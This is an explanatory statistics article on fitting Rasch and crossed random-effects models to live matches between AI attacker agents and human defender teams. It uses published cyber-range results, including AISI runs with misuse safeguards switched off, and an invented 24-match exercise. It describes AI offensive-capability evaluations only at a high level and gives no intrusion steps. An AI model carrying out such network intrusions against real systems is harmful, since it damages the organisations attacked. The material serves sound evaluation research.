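# Separating AI Attacker and Human Defender Effects with Crossed Random-Effects and Rasch-Type Models

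## What does a live match record, and why can raw win rates mislead?

Crossed random-effects models and Rasch-type models are statistical methods for estimating how much each party to an encounter contributed to its result. Education researchers use the Rasch model to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from a single table of right and wrong answers. The same methods can be used when an artificial intelligence (AI) agent attacks a computer network that people are defending. Whether the attacker gets in depends on the agent, the defenders and the network, and a list of wins and losses does not separate their effects. An analyst may be able to separate them if the design is crossed, meaning that each attacker meets several teams and each team meets several attackers. A random-effects model also treats the attackers, or the teams, as draws from a wider population, so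 the results of all of them inform the estimate for each one.

Match data are scarce because live defenders are expensive, and a given attacker may meet a given team only once or twice. The estimates therefore depend a good deal on the model's assumptions as well as on the match results. The main question about using these methods in this setting is what conclusions so few matches can support.

### Attackers, teams, scenarios and matches

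An AI attacker is a language model together with the software through which it runs commands, its instructions, and its budget of time and computation. The definition includes all of these because a change to any of them can change the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could all improve the results of its own trials (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

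A human defender team watches the network during the attack and responds to it, using whatever monitoring tools it has. Many organisations keep a standing team of this kind, called a security operations centre (SOC). A scenario consists of the network, the attacker's objective and the rules, including the time limit and the attacker's starting access. Small details of a scenario can matter a lot. In the AISI test that Zorz describes, for example, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

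A match is one live run of one attacker against one team on one scenario. "Live" means the defenders can react during the attack. A pairing is a particular attacker and a particular team, whatever the scenario.

Runs without defenders are fairly easy to repeat. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and the model completed it in three of them. Even ten runs leave the underlying success rate uncertain, since a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for 3 wins in 10 is 11% to 60%.

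Live matches can rarely be repeated ten times. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, observe that organisations do not regularly simulate intrusions on their live networks because the testing costs too much. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI's hardest range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the median successful run on it by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model made 12 runs. A human team opposing 12 runs of that length would be on duty for about 185 hours, and its wages would far exceed the cost of running the model.

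Human defenders also learn between matches. An organiser can reset a network and restart an agent with no memory of the last attempt, but a team that has defended the network once already knows it in the second match. A repeat with the same people is therefore a slightly different contest, and extra matches provide less information than the same number of exact repeats would.

### What counts as a win

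A match produces hours of logs, but the models use a single outcome per match, a win or a loss for the attacker. Someone has to choose the rule for deriving that outcome from the logs.

The definition of a successful defence can change the conclusion. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests in which two AI teams each defended a machine while attacking the other team's identical machine for 15 minutes. Across the 46 team deployments, the attacking agents gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time and the defending agents fixed at least one weakness 54.3% of the time, which looks like a clear advantage for defence. The defenders' rate drops to 23.9% if they must also keep the machine's services running throughout, and to 15.2% if they must keep the opponent out as well. Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.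 Under the contest platform's own scoring, 12 of the 23 matches were draws.

A plain win-or-loss rule can also hide what the defenders did. In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its human red team, a group that plays the attacker, against two organisations at the same time with the same playbook. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the red team reached the most sensitive systems at both. Staff at one organisation took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. Geller (2026) put this contrast in the headline, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, but a win-or-loss record would show the same result for both organisations. Each organisation was defending its own network, so even the difference in response times could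 come from the people, their systems or both.

A binary outcome can still be useful, but an estimate of "defender strength" measures how well a defender prevents whatever the organisers defined as an attacker's win. The organisers should therefore settle that definition before the first match.

### What published matches cover

Published tests mostly leave out one of the ingredients, and the best-known recent one had no active defenders. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run (11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its machines but, as Zorz reports, no security operations center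 (SOC) and no incident response by people or AI. AISI's trends report lists the absence of active defenders as a general limitation of its ranges. Results like these reflect attacker ability and scenario difficulty, but not defender strength. They also can't separate the two newer models by wins alone, since both won every completed run.

Other researchers have used AI as the defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs each scenario first without an AI defender and then with one. Automated opponents also make it possible to run many matches. The title of *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, refers to 466 matches between agents.

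The 23 contests of Balassone and colleagues are a smaller example of what pooled rates leave out. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, played every role, so the data can't be used to compare attackers. The contests used 20 different machine configurations, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. They compared the overall attack and defence rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats every observation as independent. They acknowledge that paired data usually call for other methods, such as mixed-effects models, but defend the simpler test as more conservative. The test is conservative if attack and defence tend to succeed in the same matches, as they might on a machine with an obvious flaw. But a quick repair by one team can keep the other team out. If successful defence tends to go with failed attack for this reason, ignoring the pairing can overstate the evidence.

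Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) covers the reverse of the present problem, an AI defending against human attackers. It describes two contests in which the organisers attacked every team's network live. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a qualifying round and 6th of 9 in the regional round. In the first contest, the attackers went after Claude less aggressively than the human teams. In the second, Claude did not have to protect physical devices, such as security cameras, that the human teams did. Both ranks therefore reflect an easier assignment as well as Claude's strength as a defender, and without a measure of how much easier it was, we cannot tell where Claude would have finished on equal terms.

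Exercises with AI attackers and human defenders now take place. In October 2026 the security company Positive Technologies held a Standoff exercise in which human teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. The organisers scored the teams on the quality of their investigations and on the damage to a virtual business. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) names the leading teams but reports no results for the AI attackers in that exercise. The only count it gives for agents is from a separate trial in September, in which 33 of 310 completed a full training attack. More such events are likely. Positive Technologies had already announced a range where defenders train against AI that chooses its own route (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников*), and NATO's cyber defence centre has brought AI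 agents into the offensive training of its Crossed Swords exercise (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*).

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) probably has the closest published design. The attacker was an automated tool, not a language model, and it had two settings. In the "guided" setting it headed for a particular machine, and in the "exploratory" setting it roamed more widely. Five people with experience of log analysis defended a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours. The score added the damage from the attack to the disruption from the defence, so lower was better.

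Against the exploratory attacker, the human defenders had an average cost of 2,875, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. Against the guided attacker, their average was 2,956, compared with 2,883 for doing nothing. Human defense therefore looks excellent against the exploratory attacker and pointless against the guided one. But three of the five people faced only the guided attacker and the other two faced only the exploratory one, so a difference between the two groups of people could look like a difference between the attackers.

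As of early December 2026, no published analysis appears to fit crossed effects to matches between AI attackers and live human defenders.

### An invented exercise of 24 matches

This example uses an invented exercise in place of the missing data. Four AI agents, A to D, each meet six human teams once. The organisers grade the three scenarios as easy, medium or hard to attack. The attacker wins by reaching a stated objective within the time limit; otherwise the defenders win. Each team defends one of the three networks twice, and the example assumes that the team gains nothing from the first time. Each cell gives the scenario and the attacker's result.

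| Attacker | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 6 | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy, win | hard, win | medium, win | easy, win | hard, win | medium, win | 6 of 6 |
| B | hard, loss | medium, win | easy, win | hard, loss | medium, win | easy, win | 4 of 6 |
| C | medium, loss | easy, win | hard, loss | medium, win | easy, win | hard, loss | 3 of 6 |
| D | easy, loss | hard, loss | medium, loss | easy, win | hard, loss | medium, loss | 1 of 6 |
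| Wins against the team | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 14 of 24 |

Attackers win 14 of the 24 invented matches: 7 of 8 on the easy scenario, 5 of 8 on the medium one and 2 of 8 on the hard one.

Differences in schedule don't affect some comparisons in the table. Agents A and D played the same scenarios against the same teams, and A won 6 times to D's 1. Teams 1 and 4 faced the same four agents on the same scenarios, and Team 1 lost once while Team 4 lost three times.

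Now suppose the organisers had run out of money early, and B had played only its two hard matches and C only its two easy ones. B lost to Teams 1 and 4, and C beat Teams 2 and 5, so C would lead B by 100% to 0% on raw win rates and would look much more dangerous. In the full table, B leads C by 4 wins to 3. The agents and the results of these four matches are the same in both cases. The short schedule reverses the ranking because it gives B harder matches than C, and raw win rates don't adjust for difficulty.

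A full schedule does not entirely solve the problem. In the invented exercise, every agent plays each scenario twice, which balances the agents' totals for difficulty but not the teams' totals. Teams 2, 4 and 5 each lost three of their four matches. Team 4 defended the easy-to-attack network twice and the hard one once, while Teams 2 and 5 did the reverse. Based on the overall rates for each scenario, an average team would lose 2.6 matches with Team 4's assignments and 2.0 with those of Team 2 or Team 5. Although the three teams have the same record, Team 4 did about as well as expected and the other two did worse.

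Chance is a separate problem that a better schedule does little to fix. If B and C each had an even chance in every match, they would finish level after six matches each only 23% of the time, and one would finish ahead by chance the other 77%. B's one-win lead is therefore very weak evidence that B is the better agent, even though the full schedule is a much fairer test than the short one.

### Probability, odds and logits

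Correcting for the schedule requires estimating how much a hard scenario or a strong team changes an attacker's chance of winning. Probabilities are an awkward unit for this. If a strong team lowered every attacker's chance by 30 percentage points, an attacker with a 90% chance would drop to 60%, which is plausible, but an attacker with a 20% chance would drop to minus 10%, which is impossible.

Statisticians get round this with odds and logits. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

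logit(p) = log(p/(1−p))

On the hard scenario of the invented exercise, attackers won 2 of 8 matches, or 0.25. Their odds of winning were 0.25/0.75, or one win to three losses, and the logit, which is the log of the odds, was log(1/3), about −1.10. If they had won 6 matches, the odds would have been three to one and the logit +1.10. An even chance has odds of 1 and a logit of 0, so the logit is positive when attackers are more likely to win and negative when defenders are. Swapping the two sides changes only the sign.

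A logit can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the formula p = 1/(1+e^(−logit)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 logit lowers an attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 27%, from 90% to 77%, or from 20% to 8%. A fixed step in logits changes the probability most when the match is close and least when one side was already nearly certain to win, which is roughly how one would expect a better defence to work. The logit is therefore a convenient scale for adding attacker ability and subtracting defender strength and scenario difficulty.

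## How does one equation hold attacker ability, defender strength and scenario difficulty?

Subtracting difficulty from ability on the logit scale comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In 1951, the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 young adults who had struggled with it at school. In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) recalled that these pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so nobody could directly compare a pupil's errors from one year to the next. He had about 500 other schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each, and looked for a model with one number for each reader and another for each text.

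For questions that a person gets either right or wrong, he arrived at what education researchers now call the Rasch model:

logit P(correct answer) = ability − difficulty

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a person 1 logit above it has a 73% chance. The same equation describes attacks on an undefended network if we replace the person with an agent and the question with a scenario.

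Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, argued that in such a model, a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they answered or who else took the test. The same should hold for a comparison between two questions.

His equation meets this requirement because the difficulty cancels. Suppose two attackers with abilities of 1 and 0 each play the same scenario once. If its difficulty is 0, their chances of winning are 73% and 50%. The probability that only the stronger attacker wins is 0.37, and the probability that only the weaker one wins is 0.13, a ratio of 2.7. On a harder scenario, with a difficulty of 2, their chances fall to 27% and 12%. The two probabilities become 0.24 and 0.09, and the ratio is still 2.7. The ratio always equals e raised to the difference in ability. An analyst can therefore estimate that difference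 by counting how often each attacker won when the other lost, without knowing how hard any scenario was.

Rasch explained a cancellation of this kind in 1959 to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who kept exclaiming that the person's parameter had been eliminated. Rasch said he only realised some days later why that was so important.

A drawback of the cancellation is that results both sides share provide no information about the difference between them. In the invented exercise, Teams 1 and 4 had identical schedules. Both lost to A and beat B, so only the matches against C and D separate them. Team 1 won both of those matches and Team 4 lost both, so the comparison rests on a score of 2 to 0.

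Rasch also assumed that a person's earlier answers don't affect later ones, and he left learning to other models. A team that defends the same network twice may well break that assumption.

### Adding the defenders

The Rasch model has two kinds of participant, people and questions, and a live match has three. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, extended the model to further kinds, which he called facets. The extension grew out of examinations that human judges score. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give the example of a diving competition, in which the organisers want to find the best diver although the divers perform different dives and some judges are stricter than others. For a simple pass or fail, their model is:

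logit P(pass) = ability − difficulty − severity of the judge

Here, the attacker is the examinee, the scenario is the task and the defender team is the judge. A strong team lowers every attacker's chance of winning, just as a severe judge lowers every examinee's chance of passing.

Linacre and colleagues applied a version with graded marks to 287 candidates for a certificate in preparing tissue samples. Each candidate received 15 marks from 0 to 3, five from each of three judges, and the combination of judges varied between candidates. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but after adjustment for the judges their estimated abilities were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. A third candidate, who also scored 25 but had more lenient judges, had an estimated ability of −0.19 logits. Even with 15 marks each, the evidence that the two candidates with 25 points differed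 in ability was weak (p = 0.1).

The analogy between judges and defenders is imperfect because a judge marks a finished performance, while a defender changes what the attacker can do next. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the guide to Linacre's software, the model assumes that participants act independently and that their effects add up. These assumptions are fairly natural for a well-trained judge but stronger for a team of defenders, which may know how to stop one kind of attacker and be helpless against another.

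### One prediction by hand

With an overall level added, the equation for a live match is:

logit P(attacker wins) = μ + α − δ − β

Here α is the attacker's ability, δ is the team's strength and β is the scenario's difficulty for the attacker. The overall level, μ, is the logit for an average attacker against an average team on an average scenario.

Suppose that μ is 0.4, so that the average attacker wins about 60% of such matches. Suppose also that Agent B has an ability of 0.5, that Team 1 has a strength of 0.8 and that the hard scenario has a difficulty of 1.3. (These values are made up for the arithmetic and are not estimates from the 24 results.) When B attacks Team 1 on the hard scenario, the logit is

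0.4 + 0.5 − 0.8 − 1.3 = −1.2

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%.

Suppose Team 4 replaces Team 1 and has a strength of −0.2, one logit lower. The table gives B's chances on all three scenarios.

| Scenario | Difficulty (β) | B against Team 1 | B against Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.4 | 82% | 92% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 1.3 | 23% | 45% |

Facing the weaker team adds 1 logit to B's side in every scenario, which multiplies B's odds of winning by 2.7. B's chance of winning rises by 23 percentage points on the medium scenario but only 11 on the easy one, where B was already likely to win. The model is additive, meaning that the difference between two teams is the same number of logits whoever attacks them and whichever network they defend. An analyst therefore needs only four abilities, six strengths and three difficulties to predict the odds for all 72 combinations,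 including the 48 that nobody played.

The separate numbers have no absolute meaning. If we add 2 to the ability of every attacker and 2 to the strength of every team, every prediction stays the same, so we could not distinguish the two sets of values with any amount of match data. Analysts therefore fix the zero points by convention, usually by setting the average of each group to zero. An ability of 0.5 means that B is half a logit better than the average attacker in its group, and the same agent could have a negative value in a stronger group. Team 1's 0.8 and B's 0.5 can't be compared, because they are measured from different averages. Differences within a group are meaningful as long as the schedule links its members through common opponents or scenarios.

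### The same equation as a mixed model

Statisticians outside education would call the equation a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression for wins, counts and similar outcomes that contains both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a coefficient for one named level, such as the hard scenario, estimated without assuming how the levels vary. A random effect is a coefficient that the analyst treats as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal one with mean zero. The analyst either estimates the spread of that distribution, τ, from the data or makes a prior assumption about it.

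De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011), in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*, set out the equivalence in three steps. The model adds up the effects, converts the sum from a logit to a probability, and treats the result as the toss of a coin with that probability. The Rasch model does exactly this, with a random effect for each person and a fixed effect for each question. A match needs one more random effect. In the statistical language R, a user would type:

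```
win ~ 1 + scenario + (1 | attacker) + (1 | team)
```

The data have one row per match, with a column for each name in the formula.

- `win` is 1 if the attacker won and 0 if the defenders did. The tilde separates the outcome from the terms that explain it.
- `1` is the intercept, a constant that applies to every match.
- `scenario` gives each scenario a fixed effect.
- `(1 | attacker)` gives each attacker a random effect, which shifts its logit up or down in all its matches.
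- `(1 | team)` does the same for each team.

The software works out from the rows that the two random effects are crossed.

The output is easy to misread. By default, R uses the alphabetically first scenario as its reference, so the intercept is the logit for an average attacker and team on the easy scenario. With the made-up values above, it would be 1.8 instead of 0.4, and the coefficients for medium and hard would be −1.5 and −2.7. R also adds every term, whereas the equation subtracts two of them, so a team with a positive effect in the output is weak. Its δ is that effect with the sign reversed. De Boeck and colleagues give the same warning about questions, for which the software reports easiness instead of difficulty.

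The lme4 function `glmer` fits this formula with the option `family = binomial`, though older papers use `lmer`. *Estimating the Multilevel Rasch Model* (Doran, Bates and colleagues, 2007) uses lme4 to add random effects for classrooms and schools, since pupils who share a teacher tend to resemble one another. The method allows partially crossed data, in which some combinations never occur, and most live exercises would have such gaps. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) fits such models with the package brms, which accepts the same formula and also lets the user set prior distributions for the unknown quantities.

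Software will accept a small table as readily as a large one. The invented exercise has 24 rows, while the worked example of De Boeck and colleagues has 7,584, from 316 people each answering 24 questions about verbal aggression.

#### Fixed or random?

De Boeck and colleagues note that people and questions can each be treated as fixed or random, which gives four versions of the Rasch model. When both are fixed, the standard estimates need correcting because they do not converge to the true values even in very large samples. Treating people as random removes this problem but introduces an assumption about the population they come from. Rasch considered it a main point of his 1961 paper that comparisons needed no such assumption.

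Treating questions as random effects is more contentious. In the mailing-list exchange *Rasch with lme4*, Beath and Luppescu (2009) disagreed about the random question effects that Doran and colleagues had used. Beath thought the question effects should be fixed. One objection was that test writers choose most questions for a purpose, so treating them as a sample from some distribution is optimistic. Another, which the writer admitted was pedantic, was that this is not the model Rasch used.

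Bürkner replies to the general worry that no real population is necessary. On his view the analyst should choose random effects if partial pooling is desirable, meaning that the estimate for each level draws on the results of all the others. I find no conflict between the equation and either choice, but they

 lead to different comparisons. With random effects, the estimated gap between Agents A and B depends partly on how widely all four agents vary, so the comparison is no longer independent of who else took part. A small exercise gains steadier estimates in return. The scenarios are a simpler case, because the organisers chose three particular networks and three levels say very little about a spread. The formula above therefore leaves them fixed.

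### When totals are enough

In a Rasch table where everyone answers every question, the total number of correct answers contains all the information about a person's ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability of the whole table:

(sum of each ability × that person's total) − (sum of each difficulty × that question's total) − (a term that does not involve the answers)

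Two tables of answers with the same row and column totals are equally probable, whatever the abilities and difficulties are, so they lead to the same estimates.

If two attackers play the same scenarios and win three matches each, the model gives them the same ability, even if one beat the easy networks and the other beat the hard ones. The attacker that beat the hard networks must have lost on some easy ones, and under the model those losses exactly cancel the credit for winning on harder networks. An analyst who finds this pattern has reason to doubt the model, but can't use the model to rank one attacker above the other.

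The same algebra applies with three facets. In the invented exercise, the 24 match results affect the estimates only through 13 totals: four for the attackers, six for the teams and three for the scenarios. An analyst uses these totals to estimate the overall level, three differences between attackers, five between teams and two between scenarios. That makes 11 separate quantities, with about two matches for each.

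When schedules differ, the totals still contain all the information about the effects, but teams with equal totals can receive different estimates. Teams 2, 4 and 5 each lost three matches. Teams 2 and 5 receive the same estimate, but Team 4's can differ because its networks were easier to attack.

The algebra of the Rasch model implies that it will rank agents in the same order as their raw pass rates when every agent attempts every task equally often. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 250 tasks that required finding and repairing a security flaw in real software. Each agent attempted each task four times, for 11,000 attempts in all. The researchers fitted a Rasch model, and the estimated abilities followed the same order as the raw pass rates.

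The model added a common scale for agents and tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success was 77% for the top four agents, 61% for a middle pair and 42% for the remaining five. In logits these are about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, so adjacent groups are about 0.8 apart. On a task hard enough to reduce the top group to 50%, the equation implies about 32% for the middle group and 18% for the lower one. Even the strongest agent had less than a 50% chance on 66 of the tasks.

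Each CWE-bench agent made 1,000 attempts with no opponents, and the intervals for the top four still overlapped. An attacker in the invented exercise plays only six matches, so nobody should expect the equation alone to separate B from C. The equation is useful when schedules are unequal, as they were for the candidates with 25 and 33 points, but a complete benchmark has no such differences to correct.

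### Slopes, and what to do when the model fits badly

The Rasch model assumes that an extra logit of ability helps equally on every scenario. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each scenario a slope, a, which psychologists call its discrimination:

logit P = a × (ability − difficulty)

(The number in the name refers only to the question's parameters, difficulty and slope.) If the slope were 0, ability would make no difference to the result. If it were very steep, attackers with ability just above the difficulty would nearly always win, and those just below it would nearly always lose.

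When two scenarios have different slopes, it can be impossible to say which is harder overall, because the one that is easier for a strong attacker may be harder for a weak one. Suppose the first scenario has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and the second has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 0.2. An attacker with an ability of 1 wins 73% of the time on the first and 92% on the second. An attacker with an ability of −1 wins 27% of the time on the first and 3% on the second.

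Slopes probably vary in practice. In CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar pass rates, 64% and 67%, but Astra passed some of its four attempts and failed others on only 44 tasks, compared with 66 for Opus. If their slopes were equal, two agents of such similar ability should have mixed results about equally often. Astra's more all-or-nothing results suggest a steeper slope.

Estimating slopes requires different software and much more data. De Boeck and colleagues note that lme4 cannot fit the two-parameter model, because the model multiplies unknown quantities instead of adding them. Bürkner's brms can fit it, but the user has to fix the scale first, because doubling every slope and halving every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

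The invented exercise has too little data to estimate even three slopes. On the hard scenario, A won both its matches and the other agents lost all six of theirs. An extremely steep slope, with its threshold between A and the rest, would predict those eight results with certainty. A gentler slope that gave A a 60% chance in each match and the others 10% would produce the same results 19% of the time. A likelihood ratio of about five is weak evidence for the steep slope, especially since its threshold was chosen after seeing the results. A different result in one match could also change the estimate drastically.

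With more data, an analyst may find that the Rasch model clearly fits badly, and psychologists have argued for decades about what to do then. Hambleton (1994), in *Item Response Theory*, argues for changing the model. He writes that scientists build models to explain their data, and that discarding questions that don't fit narrows what a test measures. He also quotes Rasch: "Models should not be true, but it is important that they are applicable." He adds that totals are sufficient statistics only if the Rasch model fits, so convenience is no reason to keep it when it does not.

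Andrich (1998) defends the opposite view, that the case for the Rasch model rests on what measurement requires. If slopes differ, the order of difficulty can depend on who takes the test, as in the example of the two networks. A more flexible model describes this problem but does not remove it. Andrich accepts that slopes are unequal in many data sets. In *Understanding resistance to the data-model relationship in Rasch's paradigm*, Andrich (2002) goes further, arguing that the case for Rasch models does not depend on how well they fit any data set. On this view, misfit is a reason to examine the questions and how the test was run.

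Andrich's advice is useful before an exercise, when the organisers can still run trials and replace any network that rewards a single trick. After the exercise, Hambleton's argument is stronger. The organisers presumably chose each network because they cared about attacks on networks like it, and dropping the hard scenario because of its awkward results would leave 16 matches and no evidence about hard networks.

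## Which matches must be played before the three effects can be separated?

Whether an analyst can separate ability, strength and difficulty depends on who met whom on which network, as well as on the number of matches. Organisers can check the schedule for this before anyone plays. An effect is identified if unlimited results from the same schedule would leave only one possible value for it. If a schedule does not identify an effect, repeating the same matches will not help.

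### Counting the unknowns

For the invented exercise, the equation contains 14 unknown numbers: one overall level, four abilities, six strengths and three difficulties. The convention that each group averages zero amounts to three sum-to-zero constraints:

α_A + α_B + α_C + α_D = 0

δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + δ_4 + δ_5 + δ_6 = 0

β_easy + β_medium + β_hard = 0

Each constraint removes one unknown, which leaves 11 free coefficients.

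The exercise has 24 results, 13 more than it has coefficients. This count is a weak test, because a schedule of 24 matches can easily pass it and still not separate the effects of the agents from those of the teams.

### The schedule as a graph

A better test is to draw a point for every agent and every team, and a line joining the agent and team in each match. The schedule is connected if we can travel along the lines from any point to any other.

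Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz (2002), in *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data*, give a simple procedure for checking this. It was written for workers and employers but works equally well for agents and teams. The procedure starts with one agent, adds every team it met, then adds every agent those teams met, and continues until nothing new joins the group. If any agents or teams are left over, it starts a second group. In the invented exercise, Agent A met all six teams and those teams met the other three agents, so all the agents and teams are in one group after two steps.

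The number of quantities that the results can determine is

agents + teams − groups

where the total includes one overall level for each group. The invented exercise has 4 + 6 − 1 = 9, and the two free difficulties bring the total to the required 11.

The assignment of teams to scenarios needs a separate check. Suppose Teams 1 and 2 always defended the easy network, Teams 3 and 4 the medium one and Teams 5 and 6 the hard one. Every agent could still meet every team, so the graph linking agents to teams would have no gaps, but the difficulty of each network could not be separated from the skill of the two teams defending it. CISA's red-team exercise had this problem because each organisation defended its own network. The invented exercise avoids it by having every team defend all three networks.

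### One agent, one team

Now suppose that Agent A plays only Team 1, B only Team 2, C only Team 3 and D only Team 4. Each pair plays six matches, two on each scenario, for 24 in all.

If B wins most of its matches, B may be strong or Team 2 may be weak. The results depend only on B's ability minus Team 2's strength, and we can add any number to both without changing that difference. Statisticians call two effects confounded when they always occur together, so that the results cannot separate them. The graph has four groups, and the formula gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 quantities, one for each pair. With 600 matches per pair, we could estimate those four differences very accurately but still could not separate ability from strength.

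Economists have the same difficulty with a firm that never hires and whose workers never leave. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* that high pay at such a firm could reflect its workers or its pay policy, and there is no way to know which.

A model with random effects will nevertheless give separate estimates. If the analyst assumes that agents and teams have equal spreads, the software attributes half of a pair's advantage to the agent's ability and half to the team's weakness. If the analyst assumes that the agents' spread is twice the teams', it attributes four-fifths to the agent's ability. The analyst can't use the results to check either assumption, because they only contain information about the two spreads combined.

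### Two halves that never meet

The problem is harder to notice when each agent meets several teams. Suppose A and B meet only Teams 1 to 3, on networks W and X, while C and D meet only Teams 4 to 6, on networks Y and Z. Each pairing plays once on each of its two networks, again for 24 matches. Comparisons within each half are fine because the two agents in each half faced the same teams on the same networks.

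Suppose also that A and B win 8 of their 12 matches and C and D win 4 of theirs. In logits, the raw rates are 0.7 and −0.7, a gap of 1.4. A and B might be better agents, or they might have faced weaker teams or easier networks. We can add 1 to the abilities of A and B and 1 to the strengths of Teams 1 to 3 without changing the prediction for any match played. The full equation has 12 free coefficients, and this schedule determines only 10 of them.

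If all the agents, teams and networks are treated as fixed effects, the software may drop some coefficients or report a warning, but with random effects it runs normally and returns a complete ranking. The table shows how different versions of the model divide the gap between the halves among agents, teams and networks.

| Treatment in the model | Where the gap goes | What the model assumes about the two halves |
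|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed, teams and networks random | All to the agents | Teams alike on average, and networks too |
| Networks fixed, agents and teams random | All to the networks | Agents alike on average, and teams too |
| All three random, with equal spreads | Agents, teams and networks in the ratio 3 : 2 : 3 | Any differences between the halves arose by chance |

The results are the same in every row. With fixed agents, the analyst would report that A and B are much better than C and D. That conclusion assumes that Teams 1 to 3 are about as strong as Teams 4 to 6, which none of the 24 matches tests. With fixed networks, as in the earlier R formula, the abilities of A and B average exactly zero, and so do those of C and D. The comparison between B and C then depends only on how B's results compare with A's and how C's compare with D's.

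The assumption about teams is reasonable if the organisers drew lots to form the two halves. Even then, if teams have a spread of 1 logit, the averages of two random groups of three will typically differ by about 0.8 logits. A good random-effects analysis includes this chance difference in its standard error, but it does not account for the bias introduced if an organiser put the experienced teams together because their timetables matched.

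Sharing networks between the halves would only rule out difficulty as an explanation for the gap. A and B would still be confounded with Teams 1 to 3. The organisers need matches that combine attackers, teams or networks from different halves. Two are enough in principle. A could attack Team 4 on network Y, so that we can compare A with C and D there, and then attack Team 1 on network Y, so that we can compare the networks.

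### What an indirect comparison costs

A connected schedule can still give very imprecise estimates. If an attacker has probability p of winning, one match provides p(1−p) units of information about the logit, and the sampling variance is roughly 1/[p(1−p)]. This variance is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 squared logits at even odds and about 11 when the attacker has a 90% chance of winning, so organisers learn more from close contests.

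(The figure of 4 is for planning. A single win or loss has no finite estimate in logits, and the approximation becomes good only when there are many matches.)

Suppose A and B each play Team 1 once on the same network. The team's strength and the network's difficulty cancel when we compare the two results, but the noise does not. The variances add to 8, so the standard error is √8, or about 2.8 logits. If A and C have no shared opponent, we may be able to compare them through B if A and B both play Team 1 and B and C both play Team 2. This indirect comparison takes four matches and has a variance of 16.

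| Comparison at even odds | Variance | Standard error in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents through one shared team | 8 | 2.8 |
| Two agents through a third agent and two teams | 16 | 4.0 |
| Two agents through six shared teams | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Two agents through 32 shared teams | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A standard error of 2.8 makes the comparison almost worthless. If two agents are estimated to be equal and one has an even chance of winning, the 95% interval for the other's chance runs from 0.4% to 99.6%. With six shared teams, the interval still runs from about 9% to 91%.

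In the invented exercise, each agent meets each team once and plays each scenario twice, so the difference between any two agents has a standard error of 1.2 logits if all the matches are close to even. B's lead over C, about 0.7 logits on raw rates, is well within that error. The standard error for the difference between two teams is 1.41 if they have the same assignments, like Teams 1 and 4, and 1.44 for Teams 1 and 2, which defended different mixes of networks. Adjusting for difficulty therefore reduces precision very little in this schedule. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only four matches per team.

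Long chains also depend more on the model. Comparing A with C through B assumes that B's advantage or disadvantage is the same against both teams. Kline (2024) points out in *Firm Wage Effects* that ordinary estimates of the difference between two firms also use "indirect contrasts", meaning workers' moves between other pairs of firms. A match in which neither A nor B took part can therefore change the estimated difference between them.

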